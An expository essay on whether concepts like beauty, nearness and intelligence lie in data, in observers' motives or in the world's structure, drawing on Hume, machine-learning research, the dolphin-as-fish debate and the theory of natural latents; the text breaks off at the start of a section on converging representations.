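# Whether beauty, nearness and intelligence can be found in data or in the world

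## What it means for a concept to be in the data

The words "beautiful", "near" and "intelligent" work grammatically like "square", but two people who agree on a photograph's exact size can still disagree about whether it is beautiful. Someone who calls a shop near on a dry afternoon may call it far in the rain. Philosophers have long argued about whether such words describe things, the people who judge them, or a relation between the two. The argument now has a technical side because engineers train computer programs on large collections of human judgments. A program trained on judgments of beauty, for example, might acquire the concept, or only a record of how people have used the word.

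*Concepts* (Shea, 2024) explains that in cognitive science a concept is a mental representation, something in a thinker's head that refers to things in the world and helps the thinker sort them. The dispute is about whether data settle which things the concept of beauty applies to, not whether a dataset contains that mental representation. Shea also separates what a concept refers to from what a person applies it to, because people make mistakes. Someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles still has a concept that refers to a disease of the joints. A collection of human judgments records what people applied a concept to, correctly or not.

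### A photograph, a shop and a program

*Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* (2023) compares many image sets, including OASIS, a set of about 900 photographs. Each picture's file holds pixels, which are numbers for colour and brightness. A separate table holds about 189 ratings of each picture, on a scale from 1 to 7. A column in that table can be headed "beauty" because that is what the raters were judging, and its entries are the numbers they chose.

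OpenStreetMap, a map of the world that volunteers edit, can store the shop's coordinates, its name and what it sells, but it has no entry for "near". Under the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Verifiability* policy, an entry is acceptable only if independent observers of the same feature would make the same observation every time. A mapper may record that a building is about 17 metres high, but not that it is "tall" or that a restaurant's food is delicious. "Near" would also fail this test, because a driver and a walker would enter different answers for the same shop.

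The program could be any of the language models that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks on its Intelligence Index. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations. One has 1,000 questions with right and wrong answers. Another has 66 tasks that a program does by typing commands into a computer, and an automatic check passes or fails each attempt. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the index. The records are answers, passes, fails and grades, and "intelligence" is the firm's name for their weighted average.

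### How programs learn from labels

A *label* is the category or score a person attaches to an item, such as "cat" or 6 out of 7. In *supervised learning*, a program receives many items with their labels and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs closely match the labels. Its makers then test it on new items. The labels they treat as correct are the *ground truth*, however people produced them. *Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2016) reports that researchers commonly use the average of each picture's 78 to 549 votes as the ground truth for AVA, a collection of about 250,000 photographs scored from 1 to 10.

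The same training examples can support different predictions about a new one. If every high-scoring picture shows a sunset over water, "sunset" and "water" explain the scores equally well, and a program scoring a sunset over a desert has to rely more on one or the other. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same examples equally well. People choose much of this bias. For example, engineers often train image programs to treat a picture and its mirror image as the same thing. Lao (2026), in *Position*, points out that this is reasonable for ordinary objects but harmful for road signs, because flipping a sign can reverse its meaning.

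### Four readings of "in the data"

Someone who claims that a concept is in the data, or is not, may have any of these in mind:

1. *Recorded as a feature*: the dataset has an entry for it, as a map may have an entry for a building's height.
2. *Determined by the data*: the recorded features fix it, so that no two items with the same features could differ in it.
3. *Found without labels*: a learner picks it out when it has the data but no human examples of the category.
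4. *Learnable from labels*: once people have labelled enough examples, a program can predict the label on fresh items.

In the three cases above, the data do not record beauty, nearness or intelligence as a feature of the object. The beauty ratings come closest, but they record what raters thought of the picture.

Data can determine many things that nobody has recorded. The pixels of an image determine its average brightness even if the file doesn't list it, and two sets of coordinates determine the straight-line distance between a shop and a front door. Coordinates alone don't determine whether the shop is near, if a walker and a driver can give different answers and both be right. Pixels also don't determine the score that a picture receives. In *XPASS-Vis*, Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of artworks, fashion photographs and landscape clips from 129 people, and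 differences between the items accounted for only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in single scores. But scores are not the same as beauty, so someone who thinks that many of the raters judged badly can still hold that the pixels determine which pictures are beautiful.

The word "could" matters in the definition because most photographs in a large collection have no exact duplicate, so even random labels would pass a test that looked only at actual pairs. Whether a concept is in the data also depends on which features the dataset includes. The data may determine more if "on foot, in the rain" is added to the shop's coordinates, or the rater's identity to the pixels.

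Programs given no labels sometimes arrive at categories that people use. *Converge to Surprise* (2026) describes a program that sorted MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and produced exactly one nearly pure cluster for each digit. Gadetsky (2023), in *The Pursuit of Human Labeling*, recovered the object classes in collections of photographs. The method searched for a way of dividing the photographs that simple cuts could reproduce in different numerical representations of the same images. On one benchmark, it was more accurate than a comparable classifier that was given the labels.

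Other categories are harder to find. *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria* (Kwon, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested an existing label-free method on photographs of people doing things, comparing its clusters with four moods (joyful, adventurous, relaxed and focused). The clusters matched a person's answers 25 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. On pictures of objects, the same method reached 99 per cent. The paper's own method, in which a user types the criterion in words, reached 79 per cent on mood. The typed criterion tells the program what the user is interested in, although it is not a training label.

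Whether an algorithm finds a category in unlabelled data does not by itself show whether the category is real. In *What are the true clusters?*, the statistician Christian Hennig (2015) points out that male and female are meaningful categories, but answers to an attitude survey may not form separate clusters for them. Success is just as hard to interpret, because people have already shaped most unlabelled data. Lao observes that an image search for "tiger" returns mostly centred animals in standard poses, and that cups tend to have their handles on the right. Photographers framed those pictures and somebody chose to include them. Lao does not trace everything back to people, though, since some label-free methods rely on geometry or on how separate objects move.

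MNIST also provides a clear example of a category that can be learned from labels but not found without them. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) uses a version of the dataset in which the digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other. Networks have for years classified the ten digits with better than 99 per cent accuracy, so with labels they only have to learn which class each digit belongs to. Without labels, even a program that has already found the ten digits can't identify the two classes, because ten digits can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways and nothing about their shapes favours this one. The division comes from the order of the numbers, which is not in the pictures. The program would need ten labels, one for each cluster, to learn it.

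A theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) concerns programs that search for the separate factors behind a set of images. If two independent quantities generate every image, and both follow the same bell curve, then rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities that are also independent and generate exactly the same images, equally often. A program cannot determine from any number of images which pair is the original. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even simple methods converge on the right answer as the data grow without limit. A program that learns without labels needs an inductive bias that happens to favour the right factors, though in practice it may have one.

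A concept can be learnable from labels without being one that people have or one that matters to anybody. *Task Discovery* (2022) reports a search for ways of labelling images on which neural networks generalise well. The search found labellings that no person had made, some apparently based on colour. The data can also determine a concept that is not learnable. The last digit of an image's cryptographic checksum depends only on its pixels, but no known method could predict it from examples.

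Much of the dispute about beauty, nearness and intelligence comes from confusing these readings. Image files contain no entry for "beautiful", but this doesn't mean that no program could learn to apply the word. Nor does a program's success at predicting beauty ratings on new photographs show that the pixels settle what is beautiful, since the program may have learned the taste of the people who supplied the labels.

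### One-place and two-place concepts

A simpler source of some of the confusion is that a word may need more inputs than its grammar shows. In *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) uses the example of old magazine covers on which a monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist, whom he calls Fred, finds her attractive and assumes that the monster must too. Fred has mistaken a function with two inputs, *Sexiness(admirer, entity)*, for a function with one, *Sexiness(entity)*. Leaving out the admirer is like asking whether a building is on the left or the right side of the road without saying which way the traveller is going. Yudkowsky classes Fred's mistake as a mind projection fallacy, the error of taking a fact about one's own mind for a fact about the object.

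Holding the observer fixed, a step programmers call currying, removes the paradox. The function *plus(2, 3)* returns 5, but *plus(2)* is a new function that adds 2 to whatever number comes next. In the same way, *Sexiness(Fred)* is a function of the entity alone. *2-Place and 1-Place Words* gives it the arbitrary name *Sexiness_20934*, and the woman scores 5 on it. On the monster's function she scores 0.01. Fred and the monster can both accept both numbers, because neither function takes the observer as an input, though this does not settle whose function ought to count. Yudkowsky considers it equally valid to say that "sexy" names one function of two inputs or that it names a different function of one input for each speaker.

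Map-makers and engineers routinely define concepts that depend on an observer by specifying the observer. The OpenStreetMap Wiki tells mappers to call a waterway a stream if an active person should be able to jump over it, which builds a standard observer into the definition. A photograph's average score likewise makes the typical voter the observer. Programs for what Hayashi and colleagues call personalised assessment instead take the rater as an input and predict that person's rating.

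Whether one place is near another usually depends on a purpose. In *Context-dependent 'near' and 'far' in spatial databases via supervaluation*, Minock and Mollevik (2013) write *near(x, y, c)*, where *x* and *y* are places and *c* is a context such as a ten-minute stroll. The White House is not near the Capitol in Washington for a five-minute walk, but it is for an afternoon's outing. Once the context is fixed, their program works out cut-off distances from people's examples of near and far, and only the distance between the places still has to be measured. Strictly, "near" takes three inputs here, but for this dispute a concept is *two-place* if it needs an observer or a purpose as well as an object. It is *purpose-relative* if whether it applies correctly depends on what its user is trying to do.

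### Evaluative, relational and performance concepts

Beauty is an *evaluative* concept, since someone who calls a thing beautiful normally appraises it as well as describing it. The philosopher Ryan Doran argues in *True Beauty* that the concept has two senses, a descriptive one involving intrinsically pleasing appearances and a normative one involving deeply held values. If that is right, two people could agree about how pleasing a picture looks and still disagree about its beauty.

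Nearness is *relational*, because it holds between places, and it depends on distance, which anyone can measure. People can agree on the distance and disagree only about whether it is short enough. They may also need to agree on which distance to use. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, notes that geographic systems generally use straight-line distance, which may not match what a person can reach. Surroundings can also matter. Hund and Plumert (2007) suggest that the same distance may count as near in a big city but not in a small town.

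Intelligence, at least as testers apply the word to programs, is a *performance* concept. They judge it by what a program does on tasks that somebody sets, so somebody also has to choose the tasks and decide how much each should count, which the word itself doesn't specify.

Beauty, nearness and intelligence belong in one discussion because people usually speak of each as a property of a single thing, and because they apply these concepts readily enough to label thousands of examples. But each concept also depends on something unstated, which differs among the three. Beauty depends on a person with tastes, and philosophers who define it by the response an object would produce in such a person call it *response-dependent*. Nearness depends on a purpose and a way of travelling, which a few more columns in a table might capture. An argument that works for one of the three may therefore fail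 for another.

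## The view that these concepts lie in the observer's motives

On this view, concepts such as beauty and nearness exist only in the people who use them, because beauty depends on a person's tastes and nearness on a person's purpose. The parts of this argument come from the philosopher David Hume, from a physicist's complaint about probability and from recent writing on machine learning. Most of these writers do not draw the conclusion themselves.

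### Hume's circle and pillar

The best-known slogan for the view, "Beauty is no quality in things themselves", comes from Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), where he attributes it to "a species of philosophy" that contrasts opinions with feelings. On this view, only one of a thousand opinions about a matter of fact is true, because an opinion refers to something beyond itself, but a thousand different feelings about one object can all be right, because a feeling does not represent anything in the object. Hume argues that some tastes are better than others, but he repeats in his own voice that beauty and ugliness "belong entirely to the sentiment". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, commentators who concentrate on this late essay misrepresent how closely his aesthetics fits the rest of his philosophy.

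Hume makes a fuller argument in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his book on morals. He points out that Euclid explained every quality of the circle without mentioning its beauty. Architects can describe and locate a pillar's base, shaft and cornice, but they cannot locate its beauty. Hume holds that the pillar is only a figure with certain dimensions until a spectator appears.

Leaving beauty out of a list of a circle's properties proves little, because the list might also leave out the area, which the radius still determines. Hume answers that a geometer reasons from known relations to unknown ones and so still has something to discover, while someone looking at a pillar already sees how all its parts relate. The pleasure that follows is not another fact about the pillar. A second spectator could see the same parts and feel nothing without having miscounted or mismeasured anything.

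In the appendix, Hume also connects feelings with motives. In his account, reason shows people how to get what they want but never moves them to act. Taste gives pleasure or pain, and so "becomes a motive to action". Similarly, he argues that people who didn't care about an end wouldn't care about what was useful for reaching it. Someone with no wish to reach any shop would have no use for a distinction between near and far shops. Hume gives the example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but can't say why he hates pain. The purposes behind "near" presumably also end with something that a person just wants.

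If beauty is a feeling, Hume still has to explain why it seems to belong to an object such as a pillar. Writing about causation in *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, part of his earlier *Treatise*, he says that "the mind has a great propensity to spread itself on external objects". A person who has many times seen one billiard ball set another moving feels drawn to expect the movement, and mistakes this feeling for a necessity that joins the balls. For beauty, Hume uses a metaphor, describing taste as "gilding or staining" objects with colours borrowed from feeling. Philosophers call theories of this kind *projectivism*.

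Boehm (2020), in *Hume's "projectivism" explained*, objects that Hume never explains what the spreading consists of. If people attribute the feeling itself to the object, anyone who finds a painting beautiful must think that the canvas feels pleasure. If they attribute only what the feeling is a feeling *of*, it is hard to see why the painting couldn't really have that quality. Boehm's solution draws on Hume's account of the passions, in which feelings blend like colours into something new.

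### Projection as a mistake

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who named the mind projection fallacy around 1990, treated projection as a plain error. He was troubled that writers on probability described processes as "random" or "disorderly" as if these were properties like mass or length. He distinguished two forms of the error. People may mistake something they have imagined for a real property of nature, or mistake their own ignorance for a lack of definite facts in nature. For example, a coin that has already landed under a cup is either heads or tails, and the fifty per cent chance of heads describes the knowledge of someone who hasn't looked.

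Yudkowsky's monster with the woman in the torn dress illustrates Jaynes's first form. In the essay *Mind Projection Fallacy*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that the artist probably never asked what a creature with a different evolutionary history would find attractive. The artist did not reason that all minds are alike and that a bug-eyed monster must therefore desire women. The question would not have occurred to him if the woman's attractiveness seemed to be a property of hers alone. Some readers replied that the covers only had to appeal to human buyers, and that the monster might have had other reasons for taking her. These objections slightly weaken the example but not Yudkowsky's explanation of the mistake.

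Some evidence suggests that people start attributing hidden natures to things early in life. *Machine learning and essentialism* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2022) describes the psychologist Susan Gelman's work with young children. Preschool children who hear about a newborn kangaroo that went to live with goats typically say that it will be good at hopping and will have a pouch. Five-year-olds also say that a baby switched at birth will speak the language of its birth parents. The children are right about the kangaroo and wrong about the language, although the reasoning looks much the same in both cases. So showing that people habitually project properties onto things does not settle whether a given property is in the thing.

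### Concepts as tools for getting rewards

Neither the fallacy nor Hume's metaphors explain why anyone would have such concepts. Kaj Sotala's *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015) begins an explanation with evolution. Animals that are better at finding food and mates and avoiding danger leave more offspring. A fixed set of responses won't cover new situations, so animals have to learn. As a "very very rough approximation", Sotala divides the brain into two parts. A *reward function* responds to events such as getting food with a positive or negative signal, and a learner works out how to get as much reward as possible. The mathematical theory of this process is *reinforcement learning*, which engineers also use to train programs.

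An animal learning from rewards does better if it groups situations than if it treats each one as new. Suppose an action in situation s1 brings a reward, and some action in each of s2 to s5 leads to s1. Sotala expects the animal to form one concept that covers s2 to s5, and to treat that concept as more similar to s1 than to situations many actions away.

Situations are similar here if they have a similar *value*, which is the total reward the animal can expect from that situation onwards, discounted for delay. Suppose the only reward is the food at s1, worth 5, and each step of delay reduces its value by a tenth. Then s1 has a value of 5, the four situations next to it have a value of 4.5 each, and a situation ten steps away has a value of about 1.7. The four belong together because the animal is one move from food in each of them, even if they look and smell different. This grouping is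 already something like a concept of nearness. An animal that can climb would group places differently from one that can't.

Sotala's example is a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games, reaching human level or better on 29 of 49. In a plot of its internal representations of Space Invaders, moments with similar values appeared close together, including some that looked quite different on the screen. Moments that looked alike but differed in value were further apart. Sotala calls this a primitive concept space.

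The illustration relies only on the claim that reward can determine which things a learner treats as alike, and the plot supports this. The claim doesn't require the program to have a concept of a ship or a shield. One reader doubted that it had either, since a person could quickly adapt if the ship fired downwards instead, and the program might not. The plot is weaker evidence about people, because DeepMind trained this network specifically to predict value.

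According to Sotala, things that once brought people rewards can become rewarding in themselves. A child whose parents praise sharing may eventually want to share without the praise. One researcher told him that it would not be very surprising if sexual attraction began with an inborn liking for certain smells, which the brain then linked to the looks that usually came with them. This is speculation, but such a history could explain how Fred came to find the woman attractive and why the monster, with a different history, would not.

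In the comments under his essay, Sotala added the caveat that people also seem to form concepts out of curiosity about their surroundings, with no particular reward in view, as when children discover that a glass's volume is separate from its height. He suspects that rewards guide even this curiosity, because different people are curious about different subjects. Another commenter argued that much concept formation is just the brain linking things that occur together. Individual neurons may have reward-like mechanisms, but that does not mean the whole person is seeking a reward. The account fits "near" much better than "square", and if either of them is right, it cannot cover every concept.

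### Truth and what people care about

Gordon Worley's book *Fundamental Uncertainty* argues that truth, like concepts, depends on motives. S.K.'s review *Fundamental Uncertainty: Alternate Framework and Pointwise Reduction* (2026) explains the reasoning. To know whether a claim is true, a person needs a method for testing it, but checking whether that method works also requires a method. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. Worley's answer is that people make assumptions they can't fully justify, and rely on the ones that help them achieve their goals. Usefulness depends on what people care about, so the truth they can know does too. Worley denies that this makes truth arbitrary, since evolution has shaped what people care about.

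If all knowable truth depends on care, then "square" depends on motives as much as "beautiful" does. This removes the contrast between them that the view about beauty relies on.

Reviewers have also attacked the step from usefulness to truth. TAG (2026), in *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty*, objects that if truth means correspondence with the facts, and usefulness is something else, it is difficult to show that truth depends on what anyone cares about. S.K. accepts that what people *know* depends on where they direct their efforts, but denies that the truth does. If nobody has ever cared how deep a certain lake is, probably nobody knows, but that doesn't change its depth.

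This objection seems right, but it does not refute all of Worley's case. One example in S.K.'s summary of the book is the word "cold", which applies below some temperature that varies with the speaker. The speaker's concerns may set that threshold, but a thermometer can show whether today's air is below it. In a passage that S.K. quotes, Worley also gives the world a part in truth, describing truth as "arising from the intersection of ourselves and the world as we find it".

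### Categories in the targets

Šekrst and Skansi reject an apparent objection to this view from machine learning, that if a program can learn from pictures to tell cats from dogs, the categories must have been in the pictures. In supervised learning, people supply categories such as "cat" and "dog" or "happy" and "sad" through the labels, or *targets*. Šekrst and Skansi write that *essences*, the properties a thing must have to belong to its kind, are "not present in data, but in targets". The program may not even learn to recognise the thing that the label names. One system recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the horse pictures.

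The claim that these concepts lie in the observer's motives is right about the division of handwritten digits into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, which nothing in the digits' shapes suggests. It is less convincing about object classes, because Gadetsky's method recovered many of these without labels. Šekrst and Skansi reply to such cases that people still interpret the clusters. But people name a cluster "horses" only after the method has grouped the pictures of horses. Even when people supply the labels, a program can predict them for new pictures only if they correlate with something in the data, even if that is only a watermark.

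Šekrst and Skansi hold that machine learning doesn't support any claim about whether essences exist, and they don't conclude that categories exist only in people. Their argument removes some of the evidence that categories are in the world, but it adds no evidence that they are in motives.

### The argument and its weakest step

Put together, the case looks like this:

1. Whether "beautiful", "near" or "intelligent" applies to a thing depends on an observer's motives, meaning the observer's tastes, needs and purposes.
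2. A dataset of the thing's features does not contain those motives.
3. Human labels record the judgments that the motives produced, not the motives.
4. Whatever depends on motives exists only in motives. *(This is the weakest premise.)*
5. Therefore these concepts exist in the motives of observers and in no dataset.

Hume comes closest to accepting the weak premise, but even he allows that objects have qualities "fitted by nature to produce those particular feelings". A property can depend on something without being located in it. Grass is food for a cow but not for a person, so whether it is food depends on the eater's stomach as well as on the grass.

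Some of the premise's appeal comes from an ambiguity in the word "concept". If a concept is a mental representation, as Shea defines it, then every concept exists only in minds, including "square" as much as "beautiful". Boehm similarly points out that, for Hume, the fact that the idea of a unicorn is only in the mind doesn't mean that unicorns couldn't exist in nature. Hume could correctly answer that a circle can't have feelings, but this shows only that the pleasure is in the spectator.

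Calling concepts tools does not support this view either. A tool's purpose comes from its user, but whether it works also depends on other things. Shea, who also calls concepts tools in *Concept-metacognition*, observes that they can be more or less dependable for the jobs people use them for, as physical tools can. If an animal groups s2 with a ledge above a long drop, its motives will not prevent a fall. Sotala imagines a physicist who learns that location is not a fundamental notion in quantum mechanics and decides that it is safe to jump from a sixth-floor window, although only the map has changed and not the territory.

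Motives are also facts about the world. A walker's wish to get home before dark is as real as the distance to the door, and someone could record both in a table. The Atari program's training included the equivalent of a motive, because the program received the game's rewards as well as the screen images. The claim that these concepts are "in no dataset" therefore holds at most for datasets that leave motives out.

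Sotala thinks a vast set of moral judgments might be enough for a program to learn a model of human values. In the comments he suggested having the program predict the judgments, much as a program builds a model of language by learning to predict words. Another commenter asked how the program would connect its model of human values with its own goals, and Sotala admitted he hadn't really thought about that.

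So "not in the world" has to mean something narrower than it seems to. It might mean that the property is not in the object alone. That is true of nearness and plausible for beauty, but it makes them two-place concepts, and the relation between a walker and a shop is not inside the walker. Or it might mean that nothing would be beautiful if there were no observers. Hume thinks this about his pillar, although an unseen pillar would still have the proportions that please people who see it. Intelligence fits this reading badly, because a thinker's intelligence is itself a fact about a mind. The claim would have to be that it depends on the mind of whoever is judging the thinker, but a chess player's skill doesn't depend on having spectators.

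The most defensible version of this view is that only motives make one way of drawing the boundaries between groups better than another. The distances between a house and the shops in town would be the same if nobody ever went shopping, but they wouldn't determine which shops count as near. That depends on how far people can easily walk and what errands they have. Even this version is a strong claim, and it would be hard to defend if learners with very different motives kept arriving at the same groups.

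## The view that they track structure in the world

Learners with very different motives might form the same groups because some groupings let people predict more than other groupings do. Knowing that an unseen animal is a bird lets someone guess that it has a beak and lays eggs, while knowing that a zoo bought it on a Tuesday does not. On the view that useful concepts track structure in the world, people's purposes influence which concepts they form, but the facts determine how well those concepts work. Much of the recent case for this view comes from an argument about dolphins.

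### Whether a dolphin may be called a fish

In 2008 Yudkowsky told his readers to admit that dolphins don't belong on a list of fish. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander took the opposite view in a 2014 essay. In its opening, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) reproduces, he makes fun of people who try to refute the Bible by pointing out that it says a "big fish" swallowed Jonah, when whales are not fish. He thinks the ancient Hebrews would have made no mistake in calling whales fish even if they had sequenced the genome of every sea creature.

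*Borders Are Subjective* quotes passages in which Alexander compares categories to borders. It is a fact that the Zambezi River is full of angry hippos, but whether the river is Namibian territory is negotiable. Likewise, it is a fact that whales have little hairs, but whether they are a kind of fish is negotiable. A border can't be false, though it can be stupid if it achieves nothing that anyone wanted from it.

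In Maurice v. Judd, an early nineteenth-century case recounted in *cetacean semantics*, a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil. An oil merchant had bought three kegs of sperm whale oil without an inspection, and state law required inspections of "fish oils". A leading naturalist testified that a whale is no more a fish than a man is, but the jury quickly found against the merchant. Whatever the jurors' reasons, the fact that whales nurse their young matters little for inspecting oil.

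The argument resumed in June 2021, when Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claimed on Twitter that dolphins are fish. He pointed out that if fish are defined by descent, then frogs, birds and people are fish too, because they share the last common ancestor of everything that is clearly a fish. Guppies last shared an ancestor with dolphins about 435 million years ago and with sharks about 473 million years ago, so a rule that excluded distant relatives of guppies would exclude sharks before dolphins. Soares preferred to let "fish" mean creatures that swim.

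The programmer Zack Davis answered him in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*. Davis accepts that most people don't care about a dolphin's ancestors, but argues that ancestry is connected to nearly everything else about the animal. His later essay *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* explains how. A dolphin's DNA produces both its blowhole and its flippers. Someone who sees a blowhole has reason to expect flippers, because the blowhole suggests a dolphin. But if they already know the animal is a dolphin, they learn nothing more about the flippers from seeing the blowhole. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*, and it lets one word stand in for a long list of features that go together, including ones the speaker has never checked. Davis couldn't find out how many bones a dolphin has, but he was confident that nearly all members of a given species have the same number.

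A scoring rule can make the comparison between groupings exact. The logarithmic rule gives a forecaster a penalty of −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability they gave to the actual outcome. About 97 per cent of known fish species lay eggs, so someone who knows only that dolphins are "fish" should give live birth a chance of about 3 per cent, and receives a penalty of about 5 bits when a calf is born. Someone who thinks of dolphins as mammals might give it 99 per cent, and receives a penalty of about 0.01 bits. The fish grouping better predicts whether dolphins have fins, because few mammals have them.

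Davis accepts both results. Dolphins resemble fish in some respects because they live in water, and he agrees that it is reasonable to want a short word for creatures that live there. He argues that the mammal grouping is better for most purposes because it predicts many more features, including warm blood, eyelids, milk and sleeping with half the brain at a time. People also noticed the difference long before they had a theory of evolution. Aristotle listed cetaceans separately from fishes, and German speakers have called the bat a "flutter mouse", rather than a kind of bird, since Old High German.

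The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*, by the philosopher John Dupré, gives more authority to usage. Dupré thinks that whales were fish until people were persuaded, for bad reasons, to stop calling them that, and that they are not fish now because almost all educated people are confident that they aren't. This is compatible with most of what Davis says, since he allows that "fish" has had a broader sense. The two could disagree about how the word changed and still make the same predictions about whales they haven't yet observed.

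Soares replied to Davis that he had written the thread partly as a joke and that he largely agreed with the criticism. He still doubted that viewers of a nature documentary gain much from a word that groups lungfish with lampreys and leaves out sea turtles.

### Who chooses the features

The scoring rule needs a list of questions, and the egg question and the fin question favour different groupings. Soares cares more about whether something would belong on a fruit pizza than about whether its anatomy resembles an apple's. Davis answers this kind of case by arguing that a runner with a hurt ankle who has no interest in anatomy and only wants the pain to stop still benefits from having separate words for a sprain and a stress fracture, because they call for different treatment. Doctors distinguish bacterial infections from viral ones with similar symptoms for the same reason.

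These examples show that a purpose can commit people to distinctions they would never have thought to draw, but they don't show which purposes people should have. *Kind concepts as idealised models* goes further, arguing that data alone never determine a concept's boundaries and that people must choose even the boundary of lithium. That seems too strong in one way. Once chemists sort atoms by their number of protons, they have no choice about where lithium's boundary lies, because no atom has three and a half protons. But chemists did choose to sort by protons and ignore neutrons, which is why lithium-6 and lithium-7 are both called lithium.

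The comparison with borders also has a flaw. *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, another of Davis's essays, considers a diplomat dividing a territory between two states, who can only weigh the consequences of each line. Moving a border changes who governs a town, but moving the boundary of a concept that people actually think with changes what they expect to see.

Suppose objects of one kind have three measurements close to (1, 2, 3), objects of another kind have measurements close to (2, 4, 6), and both kinds are equally common. Someone who keeps the kinds apart and finds that an object's first measurement is 2 will expect the others to be 4 and 6. Someone who merges the kinds and relies only on the merged category will expect the averages, 3 and 4.5, which are wrong for both kinds. A person could use one name for both kinds and still expect 4 and 6, but only by remembering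 the distinction without naming it.

Alexander is right that nobody can refute a choice of word, and Davis is right that the expectations that come with a concept can be wrong. They disagree less than the argument about dolphins suggests. Neither offers a way to tell, without first choosing some questions, which groupings different learners would share.

### Natural latents

In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of slides from the Topos Institute, the researcher John Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far away. For example, a container of gas has too many particles to track, and their collisions soon scramble most of the detail, but a few quantities, such as temperature and volume, are enough to predict how the gas will affect things elsewhere. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that most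 human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds would arrive at approximately the same ones. Some researchers hope that this would make it easier to train AI systems to share human concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made part of the idea precise. A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. They call a latent variable Λ *natural* over the parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

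- *Mediation*: given Λ, the parts are independent, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to recover Λ, so that the remaining uncertainty, H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), is zero or close to it.

One of their examples is a die of unknown bias, simplified here to two possible biases. A bag contains a fair die and a loaded die that lands on six half the time. Someone draws one without knowing which and rolls it 1,000 times. The chance that the first roll is a six is one in three. If it is, the chance of a six on the second roll rises to five in twelve, because the die is now more likely to be the loaded one. So the rolls carry information about each other. But for someone who knows which die it is, the chance of a six stays at one sixth for the fair die or one half for the loaded one, whatever the earlier rolls were. The identity of the die therefore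 meets the mediation condition.

Redundancy holds if the two parts are the first 500 rolls and the last 500. The fair die produces about 83 sixes in each batch and the loaded one about 250, give or take about ten, so either batch is enough to tell which die it is. A single roll is not enough, because after a six there is still a one in four chance that the die is fair. So whether a latent is natural depends partly on how someone divides the system into parts.

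The main theorem concerns two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different latent variables, each of which satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers, whichever latent he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

The two parts are independent given Bob's latent, so his latent must account for everything that one part reveals about the other. If Alice's latent can be recovered from each part alone, it belongs to this common information, and Bob's latent must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. His latent will contain Alice's under both choices only if hers can be recovered from each part alone.

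The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which a woman flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each batch has more heads or more tails. Someone who knows every flip in one batch has, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

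The proof assumes nothing about what Alice and Bob want, so it challenges the claim that only motives favour one grouping over another. But its assumptions are demanding. Alice and Bob must agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and their motives might influence the division. Many systems also have no natural latent, and the theorem does not show that ordinary words refer to natural latents. For that, Wentworth and Lorell rely on evidence such as babies' ability to learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that the babies had already identified its likely meanings.

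### Nearness and beauty under the two conditions

The length of the route from a house to a shop is nearly a natural latent. Suppose two people with known walking speeds each make the trip many times, on different days. Either person's times reveal the length of the route. Someone who already knows the length can't predict one person's times any better by looking at the other's.

"Near" does less well. If it means "within 800 metres", either walker's times are enough to tell whether the shop is near, except when it is very close to the limit, so redundancy is approximately satisfied. Mediation fails because, among the shops that count as near, one at 100 metres gives both walkers short times and one at 700 metres gives both longer times, so their times still carry information about each other. Similarly, knowing only that a coin gives more heads than tails leaves out most of the information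 about its bias. A limit of 700 or 900 metres would also do about as well as 800, so the conditions give no reason to prefer any of them, although a person with ten minutes to spare does have a reason.

For beauty, much depends on what the parts are. If they are regions of a picture, no single region reveals whether the composition works, though any of them may reveal the general colour scheme. If the parts are instead people's responses, such as the ratings that Hayashi and colleagues collected, one person's score is a poor guide to a picture's general appeal, just as one roll is a poor guide to a die's bias. Two large panels from the same population would each be a better guide. The appeal found in both panels' ratings could be roughly natural, but it would be a fact about how the picture affects that population, and people with other tastes might respond differently. "Beautiful to these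 people" could therefore meet the conditions even if "beautiful" does not.

### Networks that arrive at similar representations

Researchers can also measure whether different learners converge. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its *representation* of the input. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text.

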